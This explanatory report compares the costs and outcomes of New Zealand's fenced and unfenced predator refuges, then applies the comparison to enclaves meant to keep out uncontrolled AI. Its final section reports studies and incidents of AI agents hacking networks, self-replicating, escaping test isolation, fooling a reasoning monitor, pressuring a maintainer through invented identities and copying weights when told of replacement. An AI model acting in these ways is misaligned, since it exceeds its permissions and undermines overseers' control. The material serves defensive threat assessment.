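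Eight possums probably entered the block in the two years to July 2021, and staff caught all of them in the same headwaters. That is an average of four a year (95% interval 1.9 to 7.6). Cook and Mulgan think the true range is somewhat wider, because one possum's calls or scent may attract others. The first of the eight appeared in March 2020, so the rate over the last 16 months was nearer six a year. That is still low for such a large area. At least nine possums got into Tāwharanui, which is a twentieth of the size, in five years.

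Clearing the block of possums cost about $164 a hectare. Detecting and removing newcomers cost $15.70 a hectare a year, although that figure is extrapolated from less than six months of spending. Maungatautari costs about 34 times as much per hectare to run, but its fence keeps out nearly every introduced mammal, not just possums.

Possums are also the easiest of the main predators to hold off this way, because they breed slowly. Staff collected the camera images only every six to eight weeks, which would give rats time to multiply. Ship rats began to build up in the valley, and in March 2020 the company had to poison 863 hectares again.

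Clearing predators from the neighbouring valleys should reduce the number that arrive. A larger block also has less boundary for each hectare inside it. If the Perth block grew to 100,000 hectares and kept its shape, its area would be 8.6 times as large but its boundary only 2.9 times as long. If the same number of predators crossed each kilometre of boundary, arrivals per hectare would fall by about two-thirds. In Science Media Centre's *New Predator Free 2050 strategy sees Wellington as NZ’s first predator-free city* (2026), the ecologist James Russell, who works for Zero Invasive Predators, says the wider South Westland project has now achieved elimination across 100,000 hectares.

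### Miramar and the Russell Peninsula

Predator Free Wellington started on the city's Miramar peninsula because it had been free of possums since 2006 and the airport across its neck acts as a barrier. The peninsula has no river or mountain range to protect it. After the project eliminated rats, stoats and weasels there, its director said that staff would have to remain vigilant "in perpetuity", according to RNZ's *Rats, stoats, weasels eliminated from Wellington's Miramar Peninsula*.

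Clearing the next suburbs should give Miramar a buffer. *The challenge of making our capital city predator free* (Dreaver, 2026) reports that this second phase covers about 1,300 hectares and 60,000 people, and that more than 7,500 households have agreed to have traps or bait stations. On the western edge of this area, 124 volunteers look after 1,018 traps and bait stations across 250 hectares, or about four per hectare, according to Predator Free Wellington's *2024/25 Impact Report*.

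Expanding outwards can also weaken the defence of land already cleared. In 2025, ship rats bred unnoticed at Miramar after the project reduced the number of cameras there, partly to free staff for the new suburbs. Removing the rats took three months. If the first of them arrived by boat, or had survived the original clearance, trapping next door could not have prevented the outbreak. A buffer does help against animals that arrive overland, as a young stoat did at Miramar.

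The Russell Peninsula faces the same limit. The Department of Conservation reports that by November 2026 the project there had cleared possums from about 2,000 hectares and rats from half that area. The project hopes to double the rat-free area by September 2027. But the rats it still intercepts swim in or come by boat, and clearing more of the peninsula won't stop rats from arriving by boat.

Landowners who don't support the project can also leave gaps in the cleared area. About 98% of the roughly 1,000 landowners support it, which is unusually high, but that leaves about 20 who don't. The project's budget is around $500,000 a year, or $250 for each possum-free hectare, and it covers clearing new ground as well as protecting what has been cleared.

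### Clear more land or build more fences?

The government has chosen to clear predators from more land. The Conservation Minister's office says in the Department of Conservation's *Wellington Te Whanganui-a-Tara to lead next phase of Predator Free 2050* (2026) that the focus is moving from local projects to elimination on a larger scale. James Russell expects these projects to connect eventually. If they one day covered the country, as the 2050 goal requires, refuges could stop maintaining their fences.

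Grant Norbury is more doubtful. He told the Science Media Centre that the last animals left are usually the ones that avoid the methods already used. He thinks Wellington's reliance on trapping makes them particularly hard to remove, although the project also uses poison. He wants any declaration that the city is predator-free to be based on a calculated probability.

Carolyn King, who has studied stoats for more than 50 years, considers the national goal "out of reach at the moment". In the University of Waikato's *Stoat expert’s warning for New Zealand’s pest-free future* (2025), King supports local trapping but warns that predators return as soon as it stops. King would spend the money on more fenced sanctuaries for the most endangered species, and for remote country where trappers can't kill enough stoats and rats.

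In *End of Extinction*, James Lynch (2025), who founded Zealandia, argues that New Zealand can prevent further extinctions of forest species without removing every predator. Of the 42 forest and field birds on Lynch's list, only six need a place with no predators at all, among them the kākāpō, tīeke and hihi. The rest need no help or could live in a halo, the area around a fenced sanctuary where predators are controlled but not eliminated. Lynch proposes up to ten sanctuaries, each with at least 3,000 hectares behind a fence and a halo of up to 100,000 hectares.

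Lynch's figures allow a rough cost comparison between clearing unfenced land and building fenced sanctuaries. The national programme had cleared 80,000 hectares of its target predators by May 2024, at a cost of $300 million. Replacing Maungatautari's fence would cost an estimated $40 million, so seven fences of that length would cost $280 million. They would protect about 23,500 hectares, less than a third as much land, and running the seven sanctuaries would cost another $12.6 million a year. But the fences would also keep out cats, and the sanctuaries could hold birds that have not survived in unfenced blocks. The $300 million also paid for research and new tools, which could make later clearances cheaper.

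Remote fences would be harder to repair quickly. Maungatautari depends on a vehicle track and a crew that can arrive within 90 minutes, and until recently it had 13 rangers. A fence through mountain forest would have just as many trees that could fall on it, but its nearest crew might need a helicopter. Slower repairs would make the sanctuary depend more on having few predators outside.

Lynch would therefore trap 10,000 to 15,000 hectares intensively around each fence and drop poison from the air on the land beyond. At the usual $25 to $60 a hectare for traps and bait stations, the trapping would cost $250,000 to $900,000 a year for each sanctuary. That would add 14% to 50% to running costs like Maungatautari's.

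## Do the refuges save what they were built to protect?

The birds most vulnerable to introduced predators do far better inside New Zealand's refuges than outside, and some live on the mainland only because of fences. Large insects have increased too, but there is little evidence for lizards and frogs. Ecologists have argued since 2011 about whether fenced sanctuaries make any species safer across the country.

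### Birds in sanctuaries and ordinary forests

*Restoring Island Birds and Seed Dispersal* (Bombaci, 2018) paired three fenced sanctuaries with similar forests 25 to 40 km away that had little or no predator control. In 2016 and 2017, observers counted birds from 297 points and measured the distance to each bird, which let them correct for those they missed.

Nine of the 12 native species with enough sightings to analyse were more abundant in the sanctuaries, by an average of 0.27 to 9 birds per hectare depending on the species. Average densities did not differ significantly for the other three (silvereye, grey warbler and fantail), which descend from birds that reached New Zealand fairly recently, or for three introduced species. The table gives the 2017 densities of five native birds, in birds per hectare, with the sanctuary's figure first in each pair.

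| Bird | Maungatautari and Te Tapui | Rotokare and Tarata | Tāwharanui and McElroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tūī | 3.5 and 2.5 | 6.2 and 0.5 | 6.9 and 1.0 |
| Kererū (native pigeon) | 2.2 and 2.0 | 4.4 and 1.0 | 3.9 and 0.7 |
| Bellbird | 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 16.6 and 0 |
| Grey warbler | 1.7 and 2.2 | 2.1 and 1.3 | 0.4 and 1.2 |
| Silvereye | 3.4 and 5.8 | 5.8 and 4.9 | 3.0 and 6.6 |

Nine species were more abundant in the sanctuaries, but managers had released five of them there, and four of those five were absent from the ordinary forests. Any released birds that survived were bound to produce a difference. Tūī, kererū, bellbirds and tomtits are a fairer test, because managers had not released them there.

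Nobody had comparable counts from before the fences went up, so the sanctuaries may have had more birds to begin with. But they do not seem to have started with unusually good forest. Both Maungatautari and Tāwharanui had been logged, and botanists considered Maungatautari poor in plant species.

For several native trees, Bombaci's traps also caught between 2 and 22 more seeds per plot in the sanctuaries, apparently because more fruit-eating birds were spreading them.

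### Zealandia before and after its fence

Zealandia has bird counts from before its fence was built. *Changes in the forest bird community of an urban sanctuary* (Miskelly 2018) analysed 5,760 five-minute counts that volunteers made in 1995–98, 2002–05 and 2013–16. Over that time, species found only in New Zealand rose from 21% to 83% of the birds counted, and the total number counted rose by 52%.

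Removing the mammals changed bird numbers surprisingly little at first. Three to six years later, tūī were the only birds already living there whose numbers had clearly increased all year round. Most of the change came as released species spread. By 2013–16, four of them (whitehead, kākā, tīeke and North Island robin) were among the five birds counted most often.

Some common native birds declined as the others returned. Counts of silvereyes ended 66% below their level before the fence was built, and counts of fantails ended 57% below. Miskelly attributes the declines to competition. Both species were more common in the city's unfenced reserves during the last counts, which suggests the cause was local to the sanctuary.

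The same comparison suggests the fence mattered less for tūī. They increased 11-fold inside it, but became about as common in the city's unfenced reserves, where people controlled possums and rats.

Of the ten species that managers released at Zealandia, weka and tomtits failed to establish populations, and bellbirds declined after an early increase. But the sanctuary now has little spotted kiwi, tīeke and hihi, which all died out on the mainland after 1880. Its bird community has also become more like that of Kapiti, a predator-free island nearby. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no species in common), the difference between the two communities fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

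Some birds return by themselves. Predator Free NZ lists bellbirds, kākā and three kinds of seabird that arrived at Tāwharanui after managers created the sanctuary.

### Does a fence do more than trapping?

We can't answer this from Bombaci's comparison, because the ordinary forests had almost no trapping. Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Biodiversity outcomes in ecosanctuaries* describes an analysis by Rachelle Binny and colleagues that compared fenced and unfenced sanctuaries. They combined 447 sets of measurements, such as counts of birds and seedlings, from four ring-fenced sites, three peninsula-fenced sites and nine unfenced ones. For each year, up to 20 years, they estimated how much better native species did than they would have without predator control.

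Birds recovered fastest in the first five years at every type of site. After that, the benefit levelled off at unfenced sites but kept growing at fenced ones. Birds whose ancestors had lived in New Zealand longest, such as kiwi and hihi, gained the most.

Managers chose where to build fences and often released birds inside them, so the fences may not account for the whole difference. The analysis also found that many birds benefit without a fence. Birds began to benefit once rats left prints in fewer than about 15% of tracking tunnels, and they benefited more as that figure approached zero. Unfenced projects such as Ark in the Park can get well below 15%.

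That is low enough for some birds but not for others. *Sanctuaries, & biodiversity responses to pest control* (Innes, Binny and colleagues, 2017) lists kākā, kiwi, kōkako, robins and tree wētā among the animals that unfenced sanctuaries can support, and puts hihi, tīeke, takahē, kākāpō, tuatara and giant wētā in a separate group that needs a fence or an island.

Binny's analysis did not include pest-free offshore islands as a category, so it can't show whether fenced sanctuaries work as well as islands. Separate evidence for islands is strong. Bombaci cites a global review that found benefits for 234 land bird populations, from 110 species, after people removed mammals from islands.

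### Wētā, beetles and mice

Rats eat wētā in great numbers. Watts, Armstrong and colleagues (2011), in *Dramatic increases in weta (Orthoptera) following mammal eradication on Maungatautari*, set 40 pitfall traps, half inside a 65-hectare block that managers had just cleared of mammals and half in the forest outside. Managers began clearing the rest of the mountain two years later. The staggered timing helped the researchers separate the effect of removing mammals from the effect of a good year for insects.

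Catches of adult tree wētā rose 12-fold after the clearance (95% interval 7 to 20), and catches of other wētā rose 52-fold (30 to 89). The populations may have grown less than the catches did, because wētā that no longer have to hide from rats may walk around more and fall into more traps.

Beetles responded less consistently. *Beetle and wētā community responses to mammal eradication on Maungatautari* (Watts, Innes and colleagues, 2020) reports more ground-dwelling beetles in the same block two years after the clearance. But at Zealandia, beetle numbers fell for six years before stabilising, according to *Beetle community changes following pest mammal control at two biodiversity sanctuaries* (Watts, Thornburrow and colleagues, 2014). Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research suggests that recovering birds, or mice, may eat more of the beetles.

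The block where wētā increased had no mice after mid-2006, but most fenced sanctuaries have them. Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Hungry mice deplete biodiversity of ecosanctuaries* describes a five-year experiment at Maungatautari on the effects of mice alone. Researchers compared two separately fenced blocks, one with up to 46 mice per hectare and one with almost none. Halfway through, they removed the mice from the first block and let them multiply in the second.

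Mice reduced the numbers of caterpillars, spiders, wētā and beetles. Because the researchers switched the blocks, a permanent difference between them is unlikely to explain the result. Corinne Watts, who led the work, still thinks removing every other mammal brings a substantial gain, but warns that mice could be catastrophic in sanctuaries meant for lizards or large insects. Binny's team found too few long-term studies of lizards and frogs to say how these animals fare.

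### "Small expensive zoos"

In 2011, before most of this evidence existed, Scofield and colleagues argued that fences often create "small expensive zoos surrounded by degraded habitat" that could never sustain the species inside. They found no published study showing that New Zealand's fences helped native birds to breed or survive.

Scofield and colleagues also applied the criteria that New Zealand uses to rank threatened species, such as total population and the area a species occupies. They found that many animals now occupied a larger area because of fences, but concluded that no release into a fenced site had yet changed any species' threat status.

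Their most fundamental objection was that fenced populations could never sustain themselves. The definition they used required a self-sustaining population to be likely to persist "without human interference", and a fence needs maintenance forever. They preferred islands, which had saved the kākāpō and the black robin, and wanted to spend money first on species that would otherwise die out. They saw restoring whole ecosystems as a less urgent and partly illusory goal.

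People who ran fenced sanctuaries called the article simplistic and flawed, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Predator-proof fence study questions cost-effectiveness*. In a detailed 2012 reply, Innes and colleagues said the threat-status test was unfair because it measures population changes over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and nearly all the larger fenced sanctuaries were less than ten years old. They added that a single site would rarely change the status of a whole species.

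They rejected the definition of self-sustaining because it came from a paper about wild birds in Britain, where introduced mammals are less of a problem. Predators can also reinvade islands, so hardly any island population would meet that definition either.

Innes and colleagues agreed that islands are cheaper to maintain and harder for predators to reach, but pointed out that islands cannot represent the whole country. One classification divides New Zealand into 100 types of environment, based on conditions such as climate and soil. Three-quarters of these do not occur on any island in areas larger than 100 hectares. There were also few suitable islands left to clear of predators.

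They also objected to judging sanctuaries only by their effect on threatened species. In interviews at four sanctuaries, people mentioned indirect goals, such as education and community involvement, twice as often as the direct restoration of wildlife.

Scofield and Cullen (2012), in *Fenced sanctuaries need critical evaluation*, accepted that local projects have many goals and achieve some of them. But they said the reply had not challenged their main points, which were that nobody had properly assessed the costs or the benefits to species, and that cheaper methods could do more for threatened species nationally.

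### How the arguments have held up

Later studies have largely answered the complaint about missing evidence, at least for birds, but they mostly measure how many birds live in a sanctuary, not how well they breed or survive. Innes helped produce much of this evidence, including the paired bird counts in *Fenced sanctuaries deliver conservation benefits* (Bombaci, Pejchar and Innes, 2018) and Binny's analysis, and also worked on the insect studies. Miskelly, who took no part in the exchange, also found large gains for endemic birds at Zealandia.

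The argument about threat status is harder to settle. Innes and colleagues noted that 19 kinds of bird had improved in status between 2005 and 2008, and that managers had successfully released four of them into fenced sanctuaries. They thought it reasonable to give the sanctuaries part of the credit. But most of those sanctuaries were no more than four years old by 2008. That may have been too soon to judge them failures on threat status, but it also means their contribution to the improvement was probably small.

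It is now harder to argue that the fenced sanctuaries are too new to judge. Maungatautari's fence was 20 years old in 2026, although three generations of a long-lived bird could take longer. Fenced sanctuaries can now hold enough birds to matter nationally. Multiplying Bombaci's tīeke densities by the area of forest at each site gives about 800 birds at Maungatautari, 450 at Rotokare and 340 at Tāwharanui. The Maungatautari estimate is especially rough, ranging from about 370 to 1,250.

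Innes and colleagues are right that islands and fences both need people to guard them, but fences fail sooner when the guarding stops. Animals can find a hole in a fence within a day, whereas a remote island such as Campbell could probably go unguarded for years without a rat arriving.

The figure for mainland environments shows that islands alone can't protect them all. Innes and colleagues do not say how many of the environments missing from islands have a fenced sanctuary, so we can't tell whether fences protect the rest. Community groups usually choose the sites, often near towns. Together, all the sanctuaries in the 2019 survey, including unfenced ones and islands, cover only 0.2% of New Zealand.

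Scofield and Cullen's case for cheaper methods holds for birds such as kiwi that can live with a few predators, but not for tīeke or hihi.

### Birds that leave

Birds can fly out over the fences, which can spread a sanctuary's benefits into the surrounding land. Between 2011 and 2016, observers recorded kākā at 43 and tīeke at 19 of 100 counting stations in Wellington's unfenced forests, up to 10 km from Zealandia. At least five of the species released at Zealandia have bred successfully in nearby reserves, but Miskelly reports that cats and rats caused most breeding attempts there to fail. Innes and colleagues report that the number of tūī in gardens within 10 km of Maungatautari more than doubled after the predator clearance there.

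Birds that leave can also weaken the population inside. Suppose 100 birds and their surviving young would number 125 a year later if none left. The population shrinks if more than a fifth of the 125 leave for good. Such losses do little harm in a full sanctuary, where many of the birds that leave would have found no territory anyway, but a newly released population has no such surplus.

Predator Free NZ's *What's outside the fence matters too* describes a population of North Island robins that died out after the birds left a suitable release site for private land, where more females and chicks died.

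The same article summarises Olivia Burge and colleagues' 2021 study of the habitat around 15 fenced and three unfenced sanctuaries. Even if all the predators disappeared, many of the fenced sites would have little good habitat nearby for their birds to move into, and Riccarton Bush had none. For many sites, these results support the "degraded habitat" half of Scofield's phrase.

How much this matters depends on how far a bird will fly over open ground. A kererū can cross 33 km of pasture or water, but a tīeke is unlikely to cross more than 250 metres. Farmland surrounds Maungatautari, so its tīeke are unlikely to leave and be killed, but also unlikely to colonise another forest without help.

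### Small populations in full refuges

Once a refuge is full, its population can't grow, however well managers guard it. *Now that we have our pest-proof fence, are we safe or trapped?* (2012) points out that fences can isolate native animals in a way that would not happen naturally. Without newcomers, the animals increasingly breed with relatives, and their young are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents.

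Small populations also lose genetic variation by chance. In the simplest model, where *N* is the effective number of breeding animals, the share of variation left after *t* generations is:

(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*

After 50 generations, a population with 20 effective breeders keeps 28% of its genetic variation, one with 100 keeps 78%, and one with 400 keeps 94%. The effective number is usually well below the number of animals alive, because some never breed and others leave many more young than average. Orokonui's 46 tīeke would have been at genetic risk even if stoats had never killed them. Rotokare's estimated 450 are at less risk, but may still lose variation over a century or two.

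Managers can slow the loss by moving a few unrelated birds between refuges. They have to keep doing this indefinitely, on top of the work of guarding the refuges.

### Bird flu

Some threats can cross any fence or stretch of sea. In July 2026 a seabird found on a Wellington beach tested positive for bird flu, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Ninety kākāpō to be vaccinated against bird flu* (2026). Quarantine can keep rats off Whenua Hou, where most of the kākāpō vaccinations were planned, but it can't keep out the petrels and other seabirds that share the island and may carry the virus.

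The Department of Conservation had completed a successful vaccine trial the year before. As the virus spread through Australia, the department began vaccinating the core breeding populations of five threatened birds, including kākāpō, takahē and shore plover. Lydia Uddstrom, a vet who works with kākāpō, said no other country had done this before the virus arrived.

The vaccination plan covers 90 kākāpō, a little over a third of the species if about 250 remain. Vaccinating the hundreds of tīeke in Maungatautari's forest would be much harder. Keeping a species in several refuges protects it when a stoat reaches one, but seabirds could carry the virus to many refuges in the same season.

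## What would an enclave free of uncontrolled AI have to keep out?

An enclave is a network, site or territory that people try to keep free of uncontrolled AI while such systems exist outside. Uncontrolled AI means an active AI system that no person or organisation can direct or shut down. No such enclave seems to exist yet, but organisations already keep many networks off the internet for other reasons.

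Unlike a rat, an AI can do harm in a place without being there. It can use a stolen password, or persuade, pay or deceive somebody inside. An enclave therefore has to guard against running copies of the AI, stolen access, and people acting on the AI's behalf, knowingly or not. The table shows what each would mean in three examples.

| Enclave | Running copy | Stolen access | Person acting for an AI |
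|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated industrial control network, such as the computers that run a water plant's pumps | A model runs on an engineer's workstation | An outside AI sends commands over a maintenance link that somebody left connected | A contractor changes a setting because an AI paid or tricked them |
| Data centre with vetted hardware and software | An unapproved model uses some of the processors | An outside AI logs in as an administrator | A technician approves altered software |
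| Territory with restricted connections, such as an island that controls its cables and satellite links | A model runs on any computer, phone or television box | An outside AI operates local bank accounts or machinery over a permitted link | A resident or company takes instructions from an AI |

A control network's computers may be too weak to run a capable model, so the main threats are probably stolen access and people. A data centre is more at risk of a large model running inside it, because it has the processors such a model needs. It may also run approved AI systems, and if one escapes its operators' control, the enclave contains uncontrolled AI that never had to cross a barrier. A territory is the hardest to guard, since nobody can inspect every device in every home.

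A model's files can also sit on a disk without running. That isn't entry under this definition, but a single command could start the model, which would be. An ordinary flash drive can hold a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called its weights), which takes up about 4 GB if each parameter is stored in four bits.

### Can AI systems spread unaided?

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents would acquire money and computers, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, says METR thought authorities probably couldn't practically shut down hidden groups of such agents. METR still put testing models' general abilities ahead of setting a specific threshold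 for this threat.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then began measuring the skills involved. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) set five leading models 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably, and the researchers concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

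On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models did best at obtaining money and computers, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete every step in sequence unnoticed.

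In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the steps together. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into another computer and install a working model there. Some agents copied themselves. Others had secret weights, so the researchers gave them a different model's files to copy. The last column of the table gives the average number of attempts per working copy.

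| Agent | What it copied | Success rate | Attempts per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 6% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model | 16% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 81% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 3 |

These rates exclude runs in which the agent refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it made a copy in only 15% of all runs. Refusals offer less protection with open-weight models such as Qwen, whose files anyone can download, because people can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse.

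The computers under attack were deliberately easy targets, each with one known kind of weakness and no other defences. In one test, a Qwen agent copied itself through a chain of three such computers, starting in Canada and ending in India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and stopped the chain after the third copy.

An AI can spread even if most of its attacks fail. Suppose each copy attacks *n* computers before somebody removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability *s*. The average copy then produces *n* × *s* new ones, and the population grows if this is more than 1. For the population to grow at a 6% success rate, the average copy must survive long enough to attack at least 17 suitable computers, but at 81% two are enough. Defenders can lower *s* by securing computers, or *n* by removing copies sooner.

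The newest experiments suggest that spread may not require expensive hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested small models for the AI company Anthropic. A nine-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps of self-replication, but make mistakes when combining them. The researchers expected such models to complete the whole sequence in simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

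A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, can already do so. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on all eight machines of an isolated network in four of five runs, and on seven machines in the other. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests.

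Zhou and Freeman's team also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing $55 each. It produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. Criminals have taken over more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this sort and cheap routers. That many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with no central machine to switch off. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double within days. If it doubled every three days and never ran short of vulnerable devices, one copy would become 133,000 in about seven weeks.

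But these copies would be very slow. In the AISI test described below, the stronger of two successful models typically used 73 million tokens to take over a network. At 0.39 tokens a second, that would take almost six years. This comparison is rough because the 73 million probably include text the model read, which it can process faster than it writes. Still, in the near future, the AI most able to spread through household devices is much less able to break into a guarded enclave than a large model in a data centre is.

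There is less evidence that AI systems would try to spread without being told to. AISI's trends report found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models did attempt it. In one, by Zhang and others, more than half of the models tested tried to spread when the researchers gave them access to a group of computers and put them under operational pressure. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after being told they would be replaced. Whether these attempts count as spontaneous depends on how much pressure the researchers applied.

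Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI spreading on its own. An AI that a criminal can still switch off isn't uncontrolled, but an enclave's guards would have to stop it anyway, since they wouldn't know who was behind the intrusion. A criminal could also lose control of an AI after releasing it.

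### How well can AI break into networks?

AISI measures this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, taking over a small, weakly defended company network. A later version also beat a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The industrial test is the closest of these to the first kind of enclave, though no staff defended the simulated system.

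In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

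AISI attaches several caveats to these results. It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Some of the network's security features were also off, and its software lacked the latest updates. The computers ran automatic protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack. A mistake in the router's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

AISI says its simulated network was unusual because it ran entirely on the organisation's own computers, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. This caveat matters less for an enclave than for an ordinary company, because an isolated control network would also run entirely on its own computers. But AISI gave the models a connection to the network, whereas a properly isolated system would give them none.

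The lack of active defenders matters more. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency broke into two organisations. A water facility quickly isolated the testers and shut them out, while a government organisation failed to act on its own alerts. An AI may work faster than human testers, but 15 hours is still long enough for a team on duty around the clock to notice something. A team that reads its alerts the next morning may be too late.

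*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI, because testers may mean different things by "hardened". The result suggests that careful preparation still keeps out some of the strongest models, at least in the conditions Irregular tested.

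An enclave would have to keep improving its preparations. AISI's trends report, using outside data, put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with a new ability less than a year after a company first demonstrates that ability in its own tests.

### Networks that people wrongly believed were isolated

An enclave can fail because somebody leaves a connection open. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test systems connected.

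Anthropic was slow to discover how far the problem went. It first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, which it announced in July. That search missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 opened a security company's database with login details that an outside computer had leaked. This counts here as entering the company's network by stolen access. No copy of the model ever ran on that network, so a search for unfamiliar AI software would have found nothing.

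Monitoring an AI's written reasoning would not have been enough either. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

None of these models was uncontrolled. Anthropic could have stopped any of them if it had known what was happening, and it found no attempt to hide or evade oversight. The models were recklessly pursuing the task they had been given. But each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, a long time for a network to be open without anyone noticing.

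An AI can also break the isolation itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Those barriers were meant to keep an AI in, while an enclave's barriers would have to keep uncontrolled AI out, but both use much of the same equipment and are open to the same mistakes.

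An AI can also get in through people. An AISI test agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it, according to SecurityBrief UK. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. A data centre that vets its software depends on many people being this careful, and most of them work elsewhere.

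### Isolated networks before AI

The United States military keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet. In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malicious program on it spread through both classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn described the breach in *Defending a New Domain* (2010), while he was deputy defence secretary, and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

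Analysts noticed the program in October 2008, when it tried to contact its makers from inside a classified network. The department banned removable drives that November and partly lifted the ban in February 2010. Wired's Noah Shachtman reported in 2010 that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post in 2011 that officials had found no evidence that the program ever reached its makers or sent them any secrets.

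The program got in despite the separation, but the separation may have made it much less useful to the people who wrote it. An enclave couldn't count on the same benefit, because a self-contained AI needs no instructions from outside. Most of the successful copies in Air and colleagues' experiment carried the whole model with them and ran without external help. If such an AI also sent nothing out, defenders would lack the clue that gave the 2008 program away.

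Stuxnet, a program most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, even though their control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on removable drives. The best-known version dates from June 2009, and a security firm in Belarus identified it in June 2010. Researchers at the security company Symantec later found that an earlier version had been in circulation by November 2007, more than two and a half years before anyone identified Stuxnet.

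By then Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, according to an estimate by David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security. The program had also spread well beyond its target. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, some 60% in Iran. In February 2012, 20 months after the program was discovered, American and European officials told Reuters they believed Iranian engineers had removed it from the country's nuclear equipment, though the engineers may have finished sooner.

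In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an early version of Stuxnet into the Natanz nuclear plant. If so, someone with permission to enter the plant carried it past the barrier.

Stuxnet was about 500 kilobytes. The 4 GB model described earlier is about 8,000 times as large and needs far more computing power, so it would be easier to notice on an old control computer. But a flash drive carrying the model would look the same as one carrying Stuxnet.

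These two cases don't show how often isolated networks fail, because nobody publishes a list of the networks that stayed clean, and some infections have probably gone undiscovered or unreported. Both attacks also seem to have had a government behind them, with time and money to prepare. It is uncertain whether an uncontrolled AI could match that effort, but GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 suggests that money may not be the obstacle.

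### Who has proposed refuges from AI, and who doubts them

People have mostly proposed refuges against disasters other than uncontrolled AI. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra argued in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) that a refuge should be cut off from the rest of civilisation and able to support itself, so that the people inside could later rebuild.

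Some of the best-known suggestions for refuges from AI come from people who were building it. Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that people needed a colony on Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied, by her account, that the AI would follow them there. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing an AI as capable as people. When asked about bunkers later that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said none of this would help if such an AI went wrong.

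Nick Beckstead was also sceptical, arguing in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) that existing bunkers, submarines and remote communities already provide some of the protection that a new refuge would. He listed runaway AI among the disasters that might be too severe for any refuge to survive.

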